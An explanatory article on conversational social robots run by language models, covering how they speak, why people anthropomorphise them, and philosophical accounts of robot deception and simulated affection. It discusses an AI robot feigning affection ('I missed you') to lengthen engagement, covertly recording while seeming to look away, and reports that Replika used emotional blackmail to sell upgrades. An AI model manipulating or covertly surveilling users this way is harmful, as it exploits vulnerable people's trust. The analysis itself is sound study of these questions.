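# Conversational Social Robots: Deception, Safety and Accountability

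## What are conversational social robots, and how do they produce speech?

A social robot has a physical body and is built to interact with people through speech, gaze, gesture or touch. A conversational social robot does this mainly by talking. Some have a head, arms and a roughly human outline, while others look like a desk lamp, a doll or a furry animal. Robotics researchers have worked on them since the 1990s, and for most of that time the robots could speak only lines that programmers had written. Many developers now connect the robot to a large language model instead, a program trained on vast amounts of text that produces a reply by predicting likely next words. This allows open-ended conversation, with neither the topics nor the robot's sentences fixed in advance. It also raises questions about whether it is unethical for such a robot to mislead people about what it is, what can go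 wrong when it may talk about anything, and who is responsible for what it says and does.

A chatbot on a phone may use the same language model as a social robot, but it cannot turn towards a person, cross the room or respond to a touch on the hand. Industrial robots have moving bodies, but they handle goods, and their makers do not design them for conversation. Whether a robot is social does not depend on whether it looks human. A humanoid that sorts parcels in a warehouse does industrial work, while ElliQ, a tabletop companion for older people that looks like a small lamp beside a touch screen, counts as a social robot because its head swivels by itself and it starts conversations.

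### Where people meet them

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) draws on nine literature reviews that together cover 8,016 studies of robots. The most common settings were care and companionship, education, and public-facing services such as shops, hotels and transport hubs. The studies date from 1990 to 2023, so they show where researchers have tried robots rather than where customers now buy them.

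Some of the longest-running products are care robots. The Israeli company Intuition Robotics has sold ElliQ since 2022. It costs a $250 initiation fee plus a subscription from $40 a month, according to *Forget Gen Z* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). ElliQ lights up and speaks when its user enters the room, suggests stretching exercises and reminds them to take medicine. Public money pays for some of these robots. Washington State has authorised a reimbursement code for ElliQ under Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington*. In South Korea, local governments hand out or rent out Hyodol, a doll in the shape of a grandchild. Its maker says about 14,500 are in use in private homes and nursing homes (Malay Mail, 2026).

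Companies sell children talking toys that use language models, and researchers build robots that teach children. One of the best documented is ELLA, a storytelling robot for children aged four to six. In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed the robot in the homes of ten children for eight days. The children spent an average of 1.41 hours with it.

The most familiar robot in reception and retail is Pepper, a wheeled humanoid with a tablet on its chest. A court ordered the liquidation of its maker, Aldebaran, in June 2025, which has left support for the robots uncertain. Newer robots are in trials. A Chinese government scheme tests and deploys robots and similar products in more than 300 "priority scenarios", including retail and household services.

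The largest figures are for humanoids, and they need the most careful reading. An official of China's industry ministry said in October 2026 that the country expected to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots that year, having passed 40,000 by the end of June, as Zhang (2026) reported in *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*. This production count includes machines for factories and warehouses, and it does not show how many of the robots hold conversations or are in homes. In June 2026, ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) described a home humanoid that is both helpful and lifelike as "still mostly a pipe dream".

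### One spoken exchange, step by step

Most talking robots produce speech through a chain of separate programs, each passing its output to the next. ELLA's designers described its chain in enough detail for a reader to follow a single exchange.

The robot first picks up speech through a microphone and has to detect when the person has finished, which is surprisingly difficult. ELLA's software gives a child ten seconds to start speaking. It then ends the child's turn after 1.5 seconds of silence, or after half a second if a second program classifies the words as a complete sentence. Meanwhile, speech recognition turns the sound into text. Errors are common at this stage, especially in noisy homes. ELLA sometimes said goodbye and shut down even though the child had asked for another story, and sometimes gave feedback implying that a correct answer was wrong.

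The robot's software then sends the language model the user's words, preceded by hidden instructions, known as a system prompt, that set the robot's role, tone and forbidden subjects. It also adds a record of the conversation so far and, in some products, stored facts about the user. A language model by itself retains nothing from one exchange to the next, so when ElliQ brings up a detail from last week, that detail comes from this stored material. The software can also add descriptions of events in the room. *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (Studerus, Zhong and Vonschallen, 2026) presents software that reports a user's touch on Pepper's right hand to the model as a short written message.

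The model often runs on another company's computers. The Pepper software works with models from OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI and Google, and when those features are on, it sends the user's voice and pictures from the robot's camera to such companies over the internet. Face recognition stays on a computer in Pepper's head. Speech recognition and the language model can also run locally. *EmojiVoice* (2025) describes a talking robot that ran both in real time on a single consumer graphics card, though the language model was very small and the user had to press a button to talk.

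A model can return more than the words a robot will say. ELLA's model returns a plan with a teaching strategy and one or more short utterances, each with a facial expression, the intensity of that expression and a gesture. A second model filters live replies for unsafe content, and if it finds any, the first model has to write another reply. Speech synthesis then turns the approved text into audio. To save time, ELLA starts playing the first piece of audio while it prepares the rest.

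A robot's movements also have to match its speech. ELLA's model chooses facial expressions and gestures from a fixed library, which keeps planning fast and reliable. *RoboGesture* (2026) instead generates a humanoid's motion from the audio, so that the hand forms an "OK" sign when the voice says the word. A model can also trigger actions by naming a function that programmers have prepared. If someone asks Pepper "What do you see at the ceiling?", the model calls a function that tilts the head upwards, calls another that takes a picture, and then describes the picture.

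Studerus and colleagues cite response delays of 3.84 to 8.96 seconds on Pepper and similar robots, whereas people accept one or two seconds in conversation. Most of the delay comes from the speech steps. In the *RoboGesture* system, too, speech recognition, the language model and voice generation take longer than the motion. Speech-to-speech models are a newer way to address this delay. They turn sound into sound without converting it to text first, so they also keep the tone of voice that a transcript loses. However, developers have less control over the exact wording than in a system that passes text between steps.

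### Written lines and generated lines

In the older design, a programmer wrote every line, and rules picked one according to what the user said or which button she pressed. A care home's manager could therefore, in principle, read everything the robot might say before anyone uses it, which is a great advantage. But the design cannot guarantee a fitting reply, because people say things that nobody foresaw. Some newer systems keep part of this approach by sorting each remark into known types and giving a safe stock answer when the sorting fails. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (Qiu, Liu and Hao, 2026) mentions field trials in which many of the users' remarks received such an answer. Research robots of the scripted era often seemed more fluent than they were because a hidden person was choosing their words, which researchers call "Wizard of Oz" control.

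A language model, by contrast, will produce some reply to almost anything, but nobody has read that reply beforehand, and the same question may get a different answer tomorrow. Testers can therefore only sample what the robot might say. Hallucination, a fluent but false statement, is a persistent risk. Qiu and colleagues describe conversations between older Swedish adults and a robot running GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. The robot interrupted, repeated itself and gave outdated information. Newer models should do better on facts, but they may not fix the interruptions, which also depend on the turn-taking software.

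Users seem to benefit from the change. In a geriatric day-care unit, a robot's acceptability score rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30 and its usability score from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100 over a deployment in which its developers added a language model. They also refined the robot in other ways during that period, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the model. However, comprehension failures became rarer after the model was added.

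Generated speech can still be checked before anyone hears it. ELLA's stories came from GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, but the researchers read every story and every prepared question before a child heard them. Only the follow-up talk was generated live and depended on the robot's automatic filter. Many products for open conversation have no such reviewed material. Their makers rely on guardrails, which are instructions, filters or rules meant to keep a model's replies within set limits. Examples from care robots include a prompt that rules out medical advice, or a list of approved hospital sources that the answers must come from. Qiu and colleagues judge the safety mechanisms in recent research "relatively modest", and guardrails can fail in ways that a closed list of sentences cannot. A closed list can still produce the wrong reply, such as a harmless goodbye played to a child who wanted another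 story.

### Why people treat the machine as company

One of the ten children, a boy the researchers call Andrew, did not like ELLA because "she doesn't want to talk to me." The robot's logs recorded a speech recognition error. Andrew had mistaken a technical fault for unwillingness to talk. This is a small example of anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to things that may lack them.

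People show this tendency even with machines that don't talk. They name their robot vacuum cleaners, decorate them and even mourn them when they break, as Banino (2026) notes in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet*. Speech and a suitable shape appear to strengthen the tendency. Older Koreans interviewed for an article in the newspaper Dawn had companion robots of different makes and described them as "human" or "family". None of them used the words machine or doll. Yoon, Lee and Sohn (2026), in *Dual impacts of anthropomorphic relationships with companion robots at home*, studied Hyodol users who live alone and found that one form of their relationship with the robot was emotional warmth and attachment. Such interviews cannot show how common the attitude is, or whether people who call a robot family mean it literally.

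*Computers are Social Actors*, a 1994 paper by Clifford Nass and colleagues, gave a broader psychological account. It argued that people apply to computers the social habits they use with one another, even though they agree that a computer is not a person and should not be treated as one. In experiments with ordinary desktop computers, participants did more work for a computer that had helped them earlier. They also rated a tutoring computer with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships than one with a male voice. Nass and Youngme Moon later explained this as mindlessness: words, quick responses and a role that humans usually fill trigger familiar social scripts, which people follow without considering what they are dealing with. This matters for robots because people responded socially even though they knew they were using a machine.

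Researchers disagree about how far the finding still holds. When early experiments were repeated some thirty years later, people no longer responded socially to desktop computers. They may have developed separate habits for machines as they became familiar with them. If so, the social response to robots could also fade as robots become ordinary. Some evidence points the other way, at least over short periods. In experiments on first meetings, people who expected to meet a robot felt more uncertain, and expected to like their partner less, than people who expected to meet a human. But one brief conversation with a humanoid robot made them less uncertain and strengthened their sense of a social presence. Anthony Niemiec, an 88-year-old who has had an ElliQ for about four years, told Quiroz-Gutierrez about a similar change. He felt like "a dummy" at first, and then came to feel that "it's like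 you have somebody living with you."

Researchers have proposed two conditions for the effect. The machine must give enough social cues, and the person must see it as the source of the words rather than a channel for someone else's. A body helps with both. A robot on a table can turn its head towards the user as it speaks, and she hears the voice coming from the robot even if the words come from a data centre owned by a company she has never heard of.

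It is less clear whether a body also makes the robot more useful. Antony and colleagues cite research in which physical robots engaged and influenced people more than characters on a screen did. In one experiment, children aged four to six learned about as much from a robot as from an adult or a tablet, but strongly preferred the robot. In another, which lasted two months, children with a robot improved more in storytelling and word recognition than children with a tablet program. In a dementia care comparison, participants talked readily to a smart speaker, a face on a tablet and a robot, with verbal engagement above 94% for each, but they found the robot the hardest to use because they had to remember the name that activated it.

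A chatbot ordinarily waits until someone opens it, but a robot that shares a room with a person can start the conversation. ElliQ can speak first when a person living alone comes through the door, and Niemiec sometimes has to tell it to leave him alone for a while. To do this, a robot needs sensors that stay on around people's medicines, routines and visitors, including visitors who never agreed to its presence. Its body also lets it make an impression through more than words. The same model chooses ELLA's smile and its sentence as part of one plan, and a child who sees the smile cannot tell whether anything lies behind it.

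## When does a robot count as deceiving someone?

Whether ELLA's smile deceives the child depends on what counts as deception, and people who write about robots disagree about that. Under a set of British principles for robotics, designers should not make robots deceptive in ways that exploit vulnerable users. Designers can follow that advice only if they know which sentences, smiles and movements are deceptive. Four accounts have shaped the debate, and they differ on whether someone must intend to mislead, whether the misleading must serve a purpose, and whether anyone must end up with a false belief.

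### Four accounts

*Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception* (Sorell and Draper, 2017), an article on the difficulties of interpreting those British principles, gives the narrowest account. It counts a robot as deceptive only if someone intentionally creates the false belief that the robot is a real person or animal. Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025), restating this account in *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, add that the robot's design must explicitly mislead people. Paro, a furry robot seal that care homes use to calm people with dementia, can comfort a patient without anyone intending her to take it for a live seal, so Sorell and Draper see no deception in its use. Their test reserves a serious accusation for clear cases. But people rarely mistake a robot for a living thing for long, and the test excludes most complaints, which concern users who know the robot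 is a machine but wrongly believe that it is fond of them or has stopped filming.

*Reasoning About Deceit*, by the computer scientist Will Bridewell and the philosopher Alistair Isaac, starts from conversation instead. It summarises an account from their 2017 book chapter. Speakers normally follow standing norms, such as being truthful, relevant, brief and polite. These norms can conflict, and speakers sometimes put politeness first. On this account, a speaker deceives when an ulterior motive takes priority over the norms. A used-car salesman who says that the wheels are in great condition is lying if he knows they are bad, and bullshitting if he has no idea. If the wheels are fine but he mentions them to draw attention away from the engine, he is paltering. In each case, selling the car matters more to him than informing the customer. A deceptive statement can therefore be true, and an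 intention to create a false belief is only one of the motives that can make a statement deceptive.

Danaher (2020), in *Robot Betrayal*, finds this useful but incomplete, because robots also mislead people through their looks and movements. On his definition, a robot deceives when three conditions hold:

- It uses a signal, which may be speech or a human-like cue such as a glance.
- The signal violates the expectations that people usually attach to it, most often because it is false or misleading.
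- This serves some ulterior end, which belongs either to the robot or to a third party.

Danaher avoids the usual philosophical definitions of deception, which refer to the deceiver's beliefs and intentions, because critics accuse robots of deceiving people by appearing to have them. He expects that a robot's signals will often serve the ends of its designers and manufacturers, so he recommends asking whose motives the signals serve. He calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, after the play in which Cyrano writes the love letters that another man sends.

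Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argued in 2021 that a robot deceives someone if its appearance or programmed behaviour leads her to believe that it has feelings, understands her or cares about her, even if nobody meant to deceive her. They consider such deception wrong only if it harms individuals or society.

### Does anyone have to intend it?

The Sharkeys argue that deception does not require intention. In polluted areas, the black form of the peppered moth came to dominate because predators find it harder to see. Birds avoid the viceroy butterfly, which they could safely eat, because it has the markings of the inedible monarch. Neither insect intends to deceive. The Sharkeys also discuss the baby dolls that some care homes give to people with dementia to comfort them and prompt memories. The dolls' makers designed ordinary toys and never meant to convince an adult that they were alive,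 yet many of the people who receive them come to believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some give up their own bed so that it can sleep well. The Sharkeys take the same view of Paro. Its makers wanted it to remind people of a pet and relieve stress, but for some patients it creates the illusion of a mind.

These examples do not all support the same conclusion. The moth's colour spread because it fooled predators, so camouflage shows that deception needs no conscious plan, but it still has a function that a plain mistake lacks. Nobody designed the doll to convince adults, and no process selected it for doing so. The case for saying that a false belief is enough therefore depends on the doll, and a critic can reply that the patient is simply mistaken about it. One might find a function in the carers' decision to keep using a doll that soothes her, but that function would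 depend on the carers' purpose.

A well-known 1988 definition from biology describes deception as false communication that benefits the communicator. Heather Roff points out in IEEE Spectrum's *AI Deception* that this may exclude deception for altruistic reasons, such as a robot butler answering "Very nice" when its owner asks how he looks. It may also exclude Paro, which is there for the patient's benefit, so the definition does not quite suit the Sharkeys either.

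If deception requires neither intention nor benefit, the word could cover every mistake. The Sharkeys follow the philosopher Sissela Bok, who holds that people can deceive without lying when they are misinformed, tired or inarticulate. By that standard, a receptionist who misreads a rota deceives the visitor she sends to the wrong room. The Sharkeys can answer that this does little damage because they do not treat the word as an accusation, but it still blurs a useful distinction. Bridewell and Isaac note that a lie may call for a formal challenge, whereas a false belief may call only for education. A narrower version of the Sharkeys' account would say that a robot deceives when a lasting feature of its design predictably gives people false beliefs. This would fit their own examples and exclude the receptionist. They do not state this as a condition, but they argue that developers should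 bear some responsibility for harmful deceptions that they should have foreseen.

Researchers still have not settled when a robot counts as deceiving someone. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, define deception as a deliberate act, yet they also count human-like design as deception when the designer did not intend to deceive. They do so because roboticists often treat a human look as a pleasant extra and overlook its effect on users. That is a fair observation, but it does not resolve the inconsistency.

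Another option is to keep intention but define it without reference to a mind. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent intends an outcome if that outcome is its reason for choosing one action over another. The test is whether the agent would have been just as content with the alternative if the outcome were certain to happen anyway. For example, designers who make a robot say "I missed you" intend users to believe it if they would have dropped the line on learning that every user already believed the robot missed her, but not if they would have kept it because people enjoy hearing it, as they enjoy a line in a play. The test depends on why a feature exists, which internal documents may show, rather than on anything inside the machine.

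Sætra (2021), in *Social robot deception and the culture of trust*, argues that, strictly speaking, people deceive by means of robots and the robots themselves never do. He compares the robot to a costume that its designer wears. But he agrees with the Sharkeys that the effect on the person deceived matters more than the deceiver's intentions. He distinguishes full deception, in which someone believes that the robot is not a robot, from partial deception, in which she knows what it is but cannot help reacting as if it were alive. Partial deception is hard to explain if deception requires a false belief, because she has no false belief about the robot that she would defend. The philosophers Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel conclude that such cases need not involve deception, since human-like cues trigger emotional reactions directly. The people who responded socially to desktop computers in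 the 1994 experiments fit this description.

False beliefs are also hard to establish in practice. Wang and colleagues reviewed 26 studies of robots and people with dementia, and concluded that existing definitions make it difficult to identify when deception occurs. In one study, a man called Max responded to Paro's cooing with "Oh man, you like me?" He may have believed it or been joking. Staff had told him that Paro was a robot with sensors in its whiskers, but they also told him they thought it liked him. In another study, staff and an experimenter treated a baby-like robot as a human infant and asked whether residents would mind looking after "this baby". If a resident believed them, the case comes close to meeting even Sorell and Draper's test, although the resident would have been misled in large part by what the staff said.

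### What a robot can deceive people about

Danaher also sorts deceptive signals by their subject. In external state deception, the robot misleads someone about the world outside itself. In superficial state deception, it signals an ability or inner state that it lacks. In hidden state deception, it conceals an ability or inner state that it has. His example of hidden state deception, taken from Margot Kaminski and colleagues, is a robot that appears to look away from its user while a concealed camera keeps recording her.

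Danaher separates superficial state deception from hidden state deception because critics tend to put both under dishonest anthropomorphism, the use of human-like features to mislead people about what a machine is or does. Either can occur without the other. A robot with painted eyes falsely appears to see, but it hides nothing. If a robot averts its eyes while a second camera records, it hides the recording without faking any ability, since its eyes may work. Danaher considers this concealment far more serious and describes it as a form of betrayal.

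Sætra objects that the two forms overlap, because a robot that signals a characteristic it lacks also conceals the characteristics it has. He gives the example of a robot that fakes empathy and so conceals its lack of empathy, but this is not decisive, since a lack of empathy is hardly an ability or state that the robot has. His better example is a robot that holds its chin and pretends to ponder a question, which signals an effort it is not making and also hides how fast it can answer. One act can therefore belong to both forms, but the distinction still helps identify what the user is wrong about.

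### One care robot, three acts

In a hypothetical case, a woman who lives alone has a care robot and knows that it is a robot. It tells her that the pharmacy is open when it is closed, because its language model generated false opening hours, and nobody gains from this. When she comes home, it says "I missed you", a line its maker added because users talk to the robot for longer when they hear it. Later it turns its eyes away while a camera in its chest keeps recording for the maker. She believes that the pharmacy is open, that the robot missed her and that it has stopped watching.

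| Act | Sorell and Draper | Bridewell and Isaac | Danaher | Sharkey and Sharkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly says the pharmacy is open (external state) | No. Nobody intended the false belief, and she knows it is a robot. | No. The sentence is false, but no ulterior motive lies behind it. | No. It violates an expectation but serves no ulterior end. | Yes, on a broad reading. She believes something false. |
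| Says "I missed you" (superficial state) | No. She does not take the robot for a person. | Yes. Keeping her talking outranks telling the truth. | Not by itself. It is deceptive only if it conflicts with the robot's other behaviour. | Yes. She believes that it missed her. |
| Turns its eyes away while recording (hidden state) | No. Her false belief is about a camera. | Unclear. The account concerns speech. | Yes. The gesture misleads her and serves the maker. | Yes. She believes that it has stopped watching. |

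The averted eyes may be the most deliberate act of the three, but they don't count as deception in Sorell and Draper's column because Sorell and Draper restrict their definition to real people and animals. Someone who shares their concern with intention could drop that restriction. The averted eyes would then count if the maker meant her to think the robot had stopped watching.

The other accounts disagree about whether "I missed you" is deceptive. Under Bridewell and Isaac's theory, the line would seem excusable if the maker had added it only out of politeness, because politeness is itself a standing norm. Yet Bridewell told Gizmodo in 2017 that any robot able to signal human-like emotions would be deceptive, which is stricter than the theory supports. Danaher defends ethical behaviourism, the view that a robot's outward behaviour is sufficient evidence for how we ought to treat its apparent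 mental states, so he would compare the line with the rest of the robot's conduct. Affection from a robot that also acts against its user's interests may be false, so the secret recording could be evidence that "I missed you" is deceptive too.

By the Sharkeys' account, whether a robot deceives someone depends on how that person understands it. A robot that says "I missed you" deceives a listener who takes the words literally, but not one who hears them as a pleasantry, like the recorded thanks of a ticket machine.

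### Hallucination and the maker's interest

The invented opening hours are a hallucination, and recent work on language models is similarly divided over whether such errors count as deception. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) includes false claims about the world, which are usually called hallucinations, in its classification of deception, whether or not the model is pursuing a goal. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) treats hallucinations as inadvertent errors. It reserves "deceit" for outputs that misrepresent what the system knows, where the system intends both to mislead and to achieve an objective.

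Danaher's requirement of an ulterior end puts him closer to the stricter view, but his wording could make the requirement too easy to meet. He remarks that even the simplest algorithm "aims" to produce some output. If producing a likely next word counted as an ulterior end, every false sentence from a language model would be deceptive. The requirement is useful only if the end lies beyond the conversation and the false impression helps to achieve it.

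Hallucination may fit better under bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) classes hallucination as a form of it. The paper also reports a distinction between "hard" bullshit, which misleads an audience about the speaker's motives, and "soft" bullshit, which has no hidden agenda. Bridewell and Isaac list bullshitting as a kind of deception, but the salesman in their example does it to sell a car. A model that makes up opening hours for nobody's benefit produces soft bullshit, which would not count as deception on their account.

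The company's wish to make money is not enough to supply the missing motive in the pharmacy case. That wish lies behind everything a commercial robot says, true or false, and a customer who walks to a locked pharmacy is more likely to cancel her subscription than to extend it. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, allows that a hallucination can amount to deception without any inference about intent, but it requires a reliable causal link between the false belief and a gain for the sender, not just a coincidental benefit.

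The company's interest is more directly relevant to the tone of the reply. If the company finds that customers prefer a robot that always answers to one that admits ignorance, and adjusts the model accordingly, it gains from the false impression that the robot knows the neighbourhood. The confident tone could then be a superficial state deception about the robot's knowledge, even though the sentence about the pharmacy is an honest error about the world. Danaher's behaviourism would not excuse it, because a robot that keeps getting opening hours wrong does not consistently behave like one that knows them. The same reasoning applies when the model generates a promise to remind someone to take her medicine but the robot has no way to do so.

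In other cases, the company profits from the false impression itself. Danaher imagines a diagnostic robot that misleads patients about their health to tempt them into unnecessary treatment. Babel and colleagues cite reports that Replika, a companion chatbot, used emotional blackmail to keep people talking and to sell them upgrades. A company can also gain such an interest later. The maker of the care robot might learn that the invented opening hours send customers to a shop that pays the maker for referrals, and leave the fault unfixed for that reason. The errors would then serve a purpose they did not serve at first.

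## Is it wrong for a robot to seem to feel or care?

A companion robot that says "I missed you" may give its owner real comfort, but some critics think it is bad in itself for a person to love a machine that feels nothing. Others object only if someone is harmed. Danaher rejects the assumption, shared by both groups, that a display of affection is false merely because a robot produces it.

### Love for something that cannot love back

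One of the earliest objections concerned Sony's AIBO, a plastic robot dog that expressed six "emotions" by wagging its tail or changing the colour of its eyes. Promotional material called it "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) argued that it is misguided and unethical to offer such machines to lonely older people as companions. He thought a real pet is good company because it has experiences of its own, so it can share things with its owner and be fond of her. A robot has no experiences and can offer none of this. An owner who loves it as she would love a dog must therefore believe, at some level, that it loves her back. That belief is false, and Sparrow argued that people have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. He calls this duty weak, since some self-deception is useful, but thinks it applies when a delusion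 leads someone to devote time and energy to a worthless relationship.

He mainly blames the people who design and sell robots to create such attachments, or who can foresee that their robots will create them. The owner's mistake may be foolish rather than unethical. He does not object to a robot dog as entertainment, like a television or a spinning top. He also accepts that his argument would no longer apply if someone built a robot with a real personality.

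Sparrow argues that pleasant feelings are not enough. He imagines connecting grandparents to a virtual reality machine that convinces them they are dancing at balls and skiing downhill, while they lie in a drab nursing home room and see almost nobody. He says few people would accept this, even if the grandparents chose it. But these grandparents have lost touch with almost everything real, whereas a woman with a robot dog still knows her neighbours and what day it is. The example is therefore a better argument against replacing a whole life with an illusion than against a single comforting illusion.

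Most owners of robot pets know that they have a robot. Sparrow replies that if they still love it as they would a pet, they must be subconsciously mistaken about it. This is the most doubtful step in his argument, because people cry over characters in novels without believing that the characters exist. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, draws on philosophical work about such emotions to reject the charge that affection for robot pets is sentimental. The comparison with fiction is less convincing for a robot that talks. Unlike a character in a novel, it can greet its owner by name, and its manufacturer may advertise it as having real emotions.

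Sherry Turkle, who has studied children and computers since the late 1970s, objects to people accepting a machine's simulated feelings in place of human company. In *The Assault on Empathy*, published in Behavioral Scientist, she allows that simulated thinking may be thinking, but insists that "simulated feelings are not feelings, and simulated love is never love". A child can learn chess from a chess program because the program really plays chess. She thinks empathy requires a body and a human life, with parents, hunger and the fear of death, so more advanced robots will still lack it. She has watched older people tell robots what it was like to lose a child, and says that "no one is listening" in these conversations.

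Turkle also describes an old woman whose son had chosen to stop seeing her. The woman felt that Paro understood her, but it "understood nothing". Turkle thinks the robot created this feeling through cues such as eye contact, which prompt people to respond as if they were in a relationship. She has since extended her criticism to chatbots, warning in a keynote reported in Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023) that AI companions can erode people's emotional capacities.

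Turkle makes two complaints here. The first is that the old woman is wrong to think Paro understands her. The second is that families who give their elders simulated companions break a promise between the generations to be there for one another. This complaint would stand even if the woman knew exactly what Paro was, but it has much less force when relatives visit as often as before and the robot fills the hours between visits.

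The Sharkeys object to a robot's show of care only if the deception does harm, whatever the robot's maker intended. Sorell and Draper condemn deception by robots only when the deceiver manipulates someone for his own ends. The Sharkeys worry that if people believe a robot cares, children may miss the give and take of friendship with other children, and an older person's family may visit less because they think the robot keeps her company. They also worry that people who believe a robot understands may trust it with decisions it cannot make. For example, a robot looking after a child who picks up scissors might not be able to tell whether she is starting a craft project or about to poke them into a toaster.

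This test allows for benefits, and the Sharkeys accept that Paro can improve the well-being of vulnerable people. But applying the test requires evidence that is often missing. The Sharkeys call some of their fears about children speculative, because researchers are unlikely to get ethical approval for a study that replaces a child's friends with robots. The test also differs from Sparrow's view on harmless illusions. If a dying man takes comfort in believing that his robot loves him, and nobody is worse off, the Sharkeys have no ground for complaint. Sparrow would still say that anyone who gave him the robot hoping he would believe this had wronged him.

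### Danaher's defence

These critics all assume that the robot feels nothing. Danaher asks what evidence could settle the matter other than the robot's behaviour. He does not claim that robots have feelings, and he takes no position on what feelings ultimately are. His argument for ethical behaviourism has five steps:

1. Nobody can observe another person's feelings directly. Danaher knows from the inside that he loves his partner, but she can judge only by what he does.
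2. What a creature is made of does not override its behaviour. If a robot's whimpering is as consistent with the rest of its conduct as a dog's, only loyalty to biology would lead us to take the dog seriously and dismiss the robot.
3. The lack of a brain does not override behaviour either. If a brain has to consist of nerve cells, this is the biological requirement again. If anything that does the same job counts as a brain, a robot could have one.
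4. When we are unsure to whom we owe duties, we should include too many rather than too few.
5. Consistent and complete behaviour is therefore enough to justify treating a feeling as genuine, and a robot's display of affection is not deceptive merely because a robot produces it.

Danaher supports the third step by pointing to people who lack much of an ordinary adult's brain tissue and yet behave much like anyone else. Nobody thinks their feelings are fake. He then asks us to imagine that such a person turned out to have no brain tissue at all. He accepts that this may be impossible, but thinks we would find it hard to deny the significance of her behaviour.

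People with unusually little brain tissue still have working brains, so the real cases show only that the amount of tissue is a poor guide to feeling. Danaher's argument therefore depends on the imaginary person, and our reaction to her may have another explanation. We might assume that something inside her does what a brain does, because this is true of every human being we have met.

The fourth step is also less persuasive when the question is deception. Caution makes sense when we are deciding whether we may hurt a robot, because we lose little by sparing a machine that feels nothing. But if a widow wrongly believes that a robot loves her, and arranges her evenings and savings around it, the mistake harms her. Being cautious for her sake would mean requiring more evidence before concluding that the robot loves her.

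Danaher judges a robot's displays by whether its behaviour is complete and consistent. Painted eyes should not convince anyone that a robot can see. We should check whether its gaze follows us around the room and whether it can describe our clothes. Behaviour is complete when it includes the range of things we would expect from someone with the feeling, and consistent when none of it suggests the feeling is absent. If a robot shows some affection but does not do everything a human friend would, he regards its affection as unsophisticated rather than false. A robot that met both conditions could, in his view, be a genuine friend.

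### Can behaviour alone expose a false display?

Musiał (2023), in *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception*, argues that this view makes it impossible to tell when a robot is signalling a feeling it lacks. He illustrates the problem with three versions of a story about a couple, A and B. In the first, B does everything their culture regards as a sign of love, and even a lie detector and a brain scan support B's sincerity, but B will not marry A, so A concludes that the love is false. In the second, B marries A and then behaves much less lovingly, yet A is satisfied that the love is real. In the third, A leaves, and B treats a new partner, C, exactly as B treated A. C does not mind about marriage and believes B.

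A and C disagree about identical behaviour. Musiał accepts that one of them may be wrong, but argues that we could not find out which by observing more behaviour of the same sort. We first have to decide what the refusal to marry means, and that depends on how we explain it. Musiał builds on *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (Smids 2020), which argues that the strongest form of the theory relies on the best explanation of what a robot does, and so cannot rely on behaviour alone. Danaher later accepted this kind of reasoning as one option, but continued to hold that behaviour is sufficient evidence.

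In his best reply to Musiał, Danaher argues that we can expose what he calls a "false friend" by its inconsistency, when it acts against its user's interests. This does identify some false displays, so it is too strong to say that the theory can never find one. But we have to interpret a robot's behavior to know whether it is inconsistent. Suppose a robot tells a man with diabetes that it cares about him and then refuses to order him a cake. The refusal might contradict the affection or be the best proof of it, and we can't tell which without some idea of why the robot refused.

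The reply also doesn't protect against a careful maker. On Danaher's view, a company that removed every inconsistency from a robot's affection, purely to sell more subscriptions, would have made the affection genuine. Yet he also recommends asking whose motives a robot's signals serve, and the answer may be in a company's emails rather than in the robot's behaviour. Musiał would allow such evidence. He proposes comparing the best explanation of the robot's behaviour with the best explanation of behaviour we already accept as genuine, using anything relevant, including the designers' intentions and how the robot is built.

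Musiał's proposal has its own weakness because it accepts almost any interpretation. A user's own experience of the relationship can count as evidence, so a woman who feels sure that her robot missed her has some support for her interpretation. Musiał does not say how to choose between her interpretation and an engineer's. He leaves that for further work and thinks it will depend on values as well as facts.

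Sven Nyholm, whose criticism Musiał reports, says that we use behaviour as evidence that someone is a friend, but value the friend for what we take to lie behind that behaviour. Danaher agreed that the inner state matters, but replied that behaviour is still the only way to find out about it.

### Do language models weaken the argument?

Danaher published his argument in 2020, when most robots still followed scripts. A scripted robot says "I missed you" because a writer thought users would like it. Nobody writes the line for a language model. People who have been apart often say such things in the text it learned from, so it is likely to produce the sentence whether or not it feels anything. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. A system that has learned from human descriptions of feeling can pass our tests for feeling by repeating those descriptions.

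A behaviour, E, is evidence that a creature has a feeling, F, only if E is more likely when the creature has the feeling than when it does not. The higher the ratio P(E | F) / P(E | not F), the stronger the evidence. A dog would be much less likely to yelp and hold up its paw if it felt no pain, so the ratio is high and the yelp is good evidence of pain. A model trained on human writing is about equally likely to say "I missed you" whether or not it has the feeling, so the ratio is close to one and the remark is almost no evidence of the feeling.

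This does not refute Danaher's first step, because behaviour may still be the best evidence we have. But his conclusion requires that evidence to be good enough to justify belief, and the best available evidence can be poor. Consistent behaviour does not help much either, because the training text also contains long, coherent expressions of affection, and a robot's software can store facts about its user that keep its replies consistent for months.

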